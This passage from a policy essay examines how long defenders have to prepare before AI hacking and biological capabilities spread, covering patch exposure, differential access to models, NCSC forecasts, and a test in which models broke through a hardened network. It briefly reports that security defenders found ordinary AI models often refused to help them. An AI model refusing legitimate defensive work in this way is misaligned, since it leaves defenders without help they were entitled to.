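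Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this danger, giving the example of a single agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes enormous losses of data. They regard such concentration of power as a bigger problem than AI accidents in general. They recommend decentralisation, but customers have good reasons to choose the best model. Large suppliers can also afford better testing than small ones and can repair a fault for all their customers at once. Until the repair is ready, somebody has to be able to switch the system off and carry on without it. California could take Waymo's cars off the freeways in a day because human drivers were still available.

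## How much time the constraints give defenders

Most defences take longer to put in place than a return to human drivers. If a constraint delays attackers by a year and nobody prepares in that time, the same harm happens a year later.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability in the best AI models and its wide availability. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

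Toner, a former OpenAI board member, notes that the best AI models keep getting more expensive to train, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Governments can track the few companies with enormous clusters, but they can't indefinitely control an ability that gets cheaper every year. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. She therefore rejects a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to permanently keep dangerous models away from malicious people by tracking chips, guarding models against theft and building in safeguards.

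Toner does support using some of the same measures to buy time. Developers can lengthen the buffer by holding back a model or its open-weight equivalent, and researchers can lengthen it by predicting a capability earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. She thinks the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun by early 2025. Active Site's trial that summer found no significant uplift on its main measure, but this does not show that her warning was premature, because a warning has to come before the danger to be useful.

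A buffer is useful only if defenders finish preparing before it ends. A simple sum makes the condition explicit:

spare time = lag + time attackers still need − time defenders need

Defenders have the time attackers wait for a model they can misuse freely (the lag), plus the time attackers then need to get what the model can't supply, such as equipment or practice. If, for example, the lag is six months, attackers need another 12 months to equip a laboratory, and defenders need 15 months to prepare, then defenders have three months to spare. They lose that margin if they spend the first three months deciding whether the threat is real.

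The sum does not apply to every attacker. A criminal who gets past a closed model's safeguards, or buys access from an illegal reseller, has no lag. The buffer can also end without warning if someone finds a way to make models that are already public much better at hacking. Toner acknowledges this possibility, and Booz Allen's test, in which a cheap piece of added software closed the gap between models, suggests it is realistic. Toner also doubts that adaptation would be enough if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived at once.

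### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Computer security shows most clearly how defenders use their time. After someone finds a flaw in a program, the developer writes and tests a fix, releases it as an update, and waits for each user to install it. Attackers can exploit the flaw from the moment they have a working method until their victim installs the update.

Attackers who find a flaw before the developer does can use it until a fix exists. Even when the developer finds it first, releasing a fix gives attackers a clue, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. The update protects people who install it, but this clue increases the danger to anyone who hasn't.

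A 2017 study, cited by Murphy and Stone (2025) in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, found that skilled researchers took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into a working attack. Suppose that attackers start work on the day of the release and that AI cuts those three weeks to one day. The table gives the time during which they could attack three invented companies:

| Company installs the update after | Attack takes 21 days to build | Attack takes 1 day to build |
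|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | No exposure | No exposure |
| 14 days | No exposure | 13 days |
| 60 days | 39 days | 59 days |

The slowest company was already exposed. The largest relative change is for the company that takes two weeks, a respectable pace until recently. It goes from no exposure to almost two weeks of exposure after every release. Murphy and Stone similarly argue that weak organisations can't become safe by copying what the best defenders do today, because attackers will be faster by the time those organisations catch up.

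Britain's NCSC predicted in 2025 that the already short time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use by attackers would shrink further by 2027, Tech Monitor reported. In May 2026 the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovered flaws that had gone unnoticed for years (The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*). He expected a "forced correction" of the industry's accumulated neglect, according to Computer Weekly.

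By November the surge in security fixes had arrived. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The project that maintains Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). These counts overstate the extra work for users, because one installation can fix hundreds of flaws and the Linux project counts almost any bug that might affect security. But even a modest increase in updates can overwhelm a small team. If 50 updates arrive each month and the staff can test and install 40, the backlog after a year is 120 updates, or three months' work.

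### Why defenders are slow

Murphy and Stone divide organisations into "leading-edge" ones, such as Google, which treat security as essential and can change their systems quickly, and "trailing-edge" ones, which run old software with few security staff. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Forty per cent used two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password, and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year.

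This neglect was often a reasonable gamble. A company seldom bears all the harm when thieves take its customers' data. There were also far more vulnerable companies than trained attackers, so most companies could expect to be left alone. Murphy and Stone expected AI to remove this protection, and the rise in attacks in autumn 2026 fits their prediction.

Research on the balance between attack and defence may not reassure trailing-edge companies. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe showed in 2019 that when both sides invest little, further investment tends to favour the attacker, who needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. When both invest heavily, further investment tends to favour the defender, because a program contains a limited number of flaws and a rich enough defender might find them all. A trailing-edge company never invests enough to reach that point.

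The survey figures are a rough guide to actual safety. A small firm with no written policy but automatic laptop updates may be safer than a large one that ignores its policy. Many small firms rent their software from cloud companies, which install fixes centrally. Murphy and Stone accept that some of the leaders' spending protects their customers, but reply that most customers still run enough of their own equipment to need separate protection. That is probably true of a hospital or a factory and less true of a five-person accountancy firm.

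Shortages of money and staff explain only part of the delay. A hospital may need the manufacturer's approval before it changes the software in a scanner, and a public body may have to wait for next year's budget and then invite bids. Lawyers may object to letting an AI agent probe systems that belong partly to a supplier. Managers also have good reason to test updates before installing them, as the faulty CrowdStrike update showed.

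An attacker needs nobody's approval and loses little if a tool breaks something. Martin reports that the NCSC's David Chismon cited a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake to explain why defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers: attackers' problems are technical, while defenders' problems are political. Better AI helps directly with technical problems. It can write a fix in minutes, but defenders may still need a finance director to agree to close the payroll system for an afternoon while they install it.

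### Giving defenders the best models first

One proposal for using the buffer, called differential access, is for developers to give defenders a new model's hacking abilities before anyone else. Developers would encourage wide use of modest abilities, but would verify users' identities and monitor their activity for more dangerous ones. They would reserve the most dangerous abilities for a handful of trusted organisations, which could run tests on behalf of others. Defenders would have to show greater competence to get more capable models.

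AI companies already do something similar. In spring 2026, they kept models including Anthropic's Mythos Preview from the public while software suppliers used them to find and fix flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled "Vulnerability Patch Wave"*. In August, OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of an existing model with fewer restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) notes that many defenders had found the ordinary models often refused to help them. A few days earlier, OpenAI had given defenders the kind of early warning Toner wants by announcing that it was delaying its next model, Astra, after tests revealed critical hacking abilities.

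Differential access favours organisations that are already strong. A small water company would not qualify for the most capable models and might have nobody who could use them. Developers can partly solve this by giving access to defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers and security companies. Those defenders can find and fix flaws faster, but the water company still has to install the updates, and each fix released gives attackers more clues about any system it hasn't updated. Unless the slowest organisations get help installing updates, early access could leave them worse off for a time.

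Vetting can also fail, since an approved user may misuse the model or lose control of a login. Admitting fewer people reduces these risks but also reduces the benefit, so the right number depends on how soon attackers will have an equivalent model anyway. When an open-weight version is only weeks away, developers have little reason to keep defenders out.

### The NCSC's forecasts to 2028

The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) assesses the threat up to 2028. The agency thinks it "highly likely" that by then criminals will have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure, and expects China and Russia to use AI routinely in their cyber operations, as Martin reports. It also thinks attackers will "likely" be using AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale (RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*).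 In British intelligence assessments, "likely" means a probability of roughly 55% to 75%, and "highly likely" means 80% to 90%.

The forecast about old technology may have been too cautious. When Horne spoke on 3 November of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months, experts had not yet seen attacks increase to match the number of flaws being discovered. Three weeks later, his agency reported that attacks had been rising since September.

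Horne blamed the danger on decades of "tech on the cheap", in which organisations delay upgrades and keep running systems their makers no longer support. The NCSC still believes defenders will keep a structural advantage, because they own the network and can change it, monitor it and decide what counts as normal behaviour on it. An organisation that has no record of which machines it owns gains little from that advantage.

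### What the Zero Energy test lacked

On 1 December, the NCSC's Peter Haigh published a post calling for a response to the AI Security Institute's results on Zero Energy, the hardened network that two OpenAI models had broken through in every completed run. The institute had spent five months building the network and had expected it to stay difficult for much longer. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the typical time and cost of a successful run:

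| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. At these prices, an attacker can afford to fail often. If only one in 100 attempts worked against real companies, and each attempt cost $168, a success would cost $16,800 on average, much less than ransomware gangs usually demand from a large company. The actual cost could be higher because failed attempts may run longer.

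The Zero Energy test network had automated security controls but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network was also smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users. The lack of users and cloud systems gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search. A configuration mistake gave them more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended, although they had no passwords. The test is therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking into one from outside. The institute plans to test the two skills separately in the next version.

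The absence of a security team is probably the most important difference. A typical run lasted 15 hours, so a team that spotted the intrusion in the first hour would have had about 14 hours to isolate the affected machines. But many organisations have nobody watching at night. An attack that began at six on a Friday evening could be over by half past nine on Saturday morning, two days before the staff returned.

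Haigh acknowledged these limits in the post, saying that the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). But the NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of the government's basic security standards. It considered any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. Its first recommendation was to disconnect anything that doesn't need to be on the internet and patch the rest within hours rather than days.

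Tests by the security company Irregular also suggest a large but incomplete advance. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, models had to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% and 17%. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges.

### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI estimated six to seven months in October. If the four-to-seven-month lag holds, an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November, would appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027. The NCSC likewise expects open models to reach comparable cyber capability during 2027.

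That date is uncertain in both directions. The institute cautioned that its July result can't be used to predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that closed models have made since April. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, because it had not tried to get their best performance.

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the task. On short exercises that each test one skill, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did well on the short exercises, but on the long attack it did worse than even a lesser closed model from seven months earlier. The institute couldn't tell whether the open models lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long plan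 going.

Small differences in reliability would produce this pattern because they compound over a long chain of steps. But the institute tested far fewer simulated networks than short exercises, so the longer lag is less certain than the shorter one.

Falling costs let more people use a capability once it is public. The institute compared the costs of pairs of models on tasks that both models always solved. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, while Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, cost $12.50. A budget that paid for 100 attempts with Opus 4.5 would therefore pay for more than 4,000 with V4-Pro. In another pair, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. These figures use advertised prices and leave out the harder tasks on which a cheap model may fail.

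### Why physical constraints may last longer

Laboratories are much harder to reproduce than open-weight models, which anyone can copy in an afternoon. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* similarly argues that controls on nuclear weapons have been at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, though enforcement has also taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force.

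Few physical constraints are as strong as the difficulty of getting enriched uranium. Synthetic DNA is much easier to buy, even where suppliers screen their orders. But the second term in the buffer sum stays large as long as an attacker has to obtain materials and learn to handle them, and a new open-weight model does not automatically reduce it. In hacking, where software can do nearly all the work, that term is close to zero, so the lag is almost the entire buffer.

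A biological buffer may therefore last longer than a cyber one, but its length is harder to estimate. The institute's figures cover only hacking, and no comparable series tracks how open-weight models affect laboratory work. Cheap robots or careless remote laboratories could shorten the buffer even if AI models stopped improving.

### Defences that take years

Defenders in other fields usually need more time than those who protect software:

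| Defence | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a software fix | The NCSC's advice for systems exposed to the internet | Hours |
| Developing a vaccine | Covid-19, from publication of the virus's genome to the first British authorisation | 11 months |
| Training police | Probation for a new officer in England | 2 to 3 years |
| Changing payment rules | Refunds for British victims of payment fraud, from a consumer group's formal complaint in 2016 to compulsory refunds in 2024 | 8 years |

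The comparison overstates how quickly software can be defended, because the first row assumes that a fix already exists. Replacing a hospital's old computers can take as long as training a police officer. Preparation also speeds up the response in every field. Covid-19 vaccines arrived quickly partly because scientists had studied related viruses for years, and a bank that already has the legal power to delay payments can use it the same day.

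If defenders began only when a dangerous model appeared, a lag of four to seven months would be too short for any of the last three. Even a vaccine developed at the speed of 2020 would come at least four months after the open-weight copy. Slow defences therefore have to start from a forecast, before anyone can prove that they are necessary. Toner suggests developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment, and improving outbreak monitoring. She offers these as a non-specialist's examples, but none of them requires knowing in advance which pathogen an attacker would choose.

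Starting early also means sometimes paying to prepare for a threat that never comes. That is easier to justify when the preparations have other uses. Stockpiled masks would help in a natural pandemic, and police who learned to trace cryptocurrency could use that skill in many ordinary fraud investigations.

### Resilience instead of reliance on attackers' difficulties

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) recommends more effort on adaptation, and on the resilience that makes it possible, alongside controls on AI models. Adaptation can help people avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it or recover from it. For example, a company might disconnect an old server, monitor its remaining machines and keep backups it has practised restoring.

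Unlike attackers' lack of skill or labour, these protections don't disappear when a better model comes out. Disconnecting a server from the internet stops attackers from reaching any of its flaws that way, including ones nobody has discovered. In Risky Business' *NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"*, Whitehouse says that installing fixes faster will help organisations only to a point and that they also need to expose less to the internet.

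Better recovery lowers total harm by reducing the damage from each successful attack. If AI triples the number of successful attacks, but better backups cut the average damage from $200,000 to $50,000, total harm falls by a quarter. The same backups help when an update or a company's own AI agent accidentally destroys data.

In a project called DROMOS, the British government used advanced AI to search its own networks and found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical. According to Martin, it has set aside £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Another £60 million will pay for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents. Finding more problems will help only if somebody fixes them. The government also plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches that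 their insecure products cause, which would give them a reason to build safer software.

Resilience is also harder for some organisations to achieve. Those that neglected their updates often never tested their backups, and they may need outside money or staff to do either. Some losses are permanent however well an organisation prepares. A hospital can restore its appointment system from a backup, but it can't make patients' records private again once a thief has published them.
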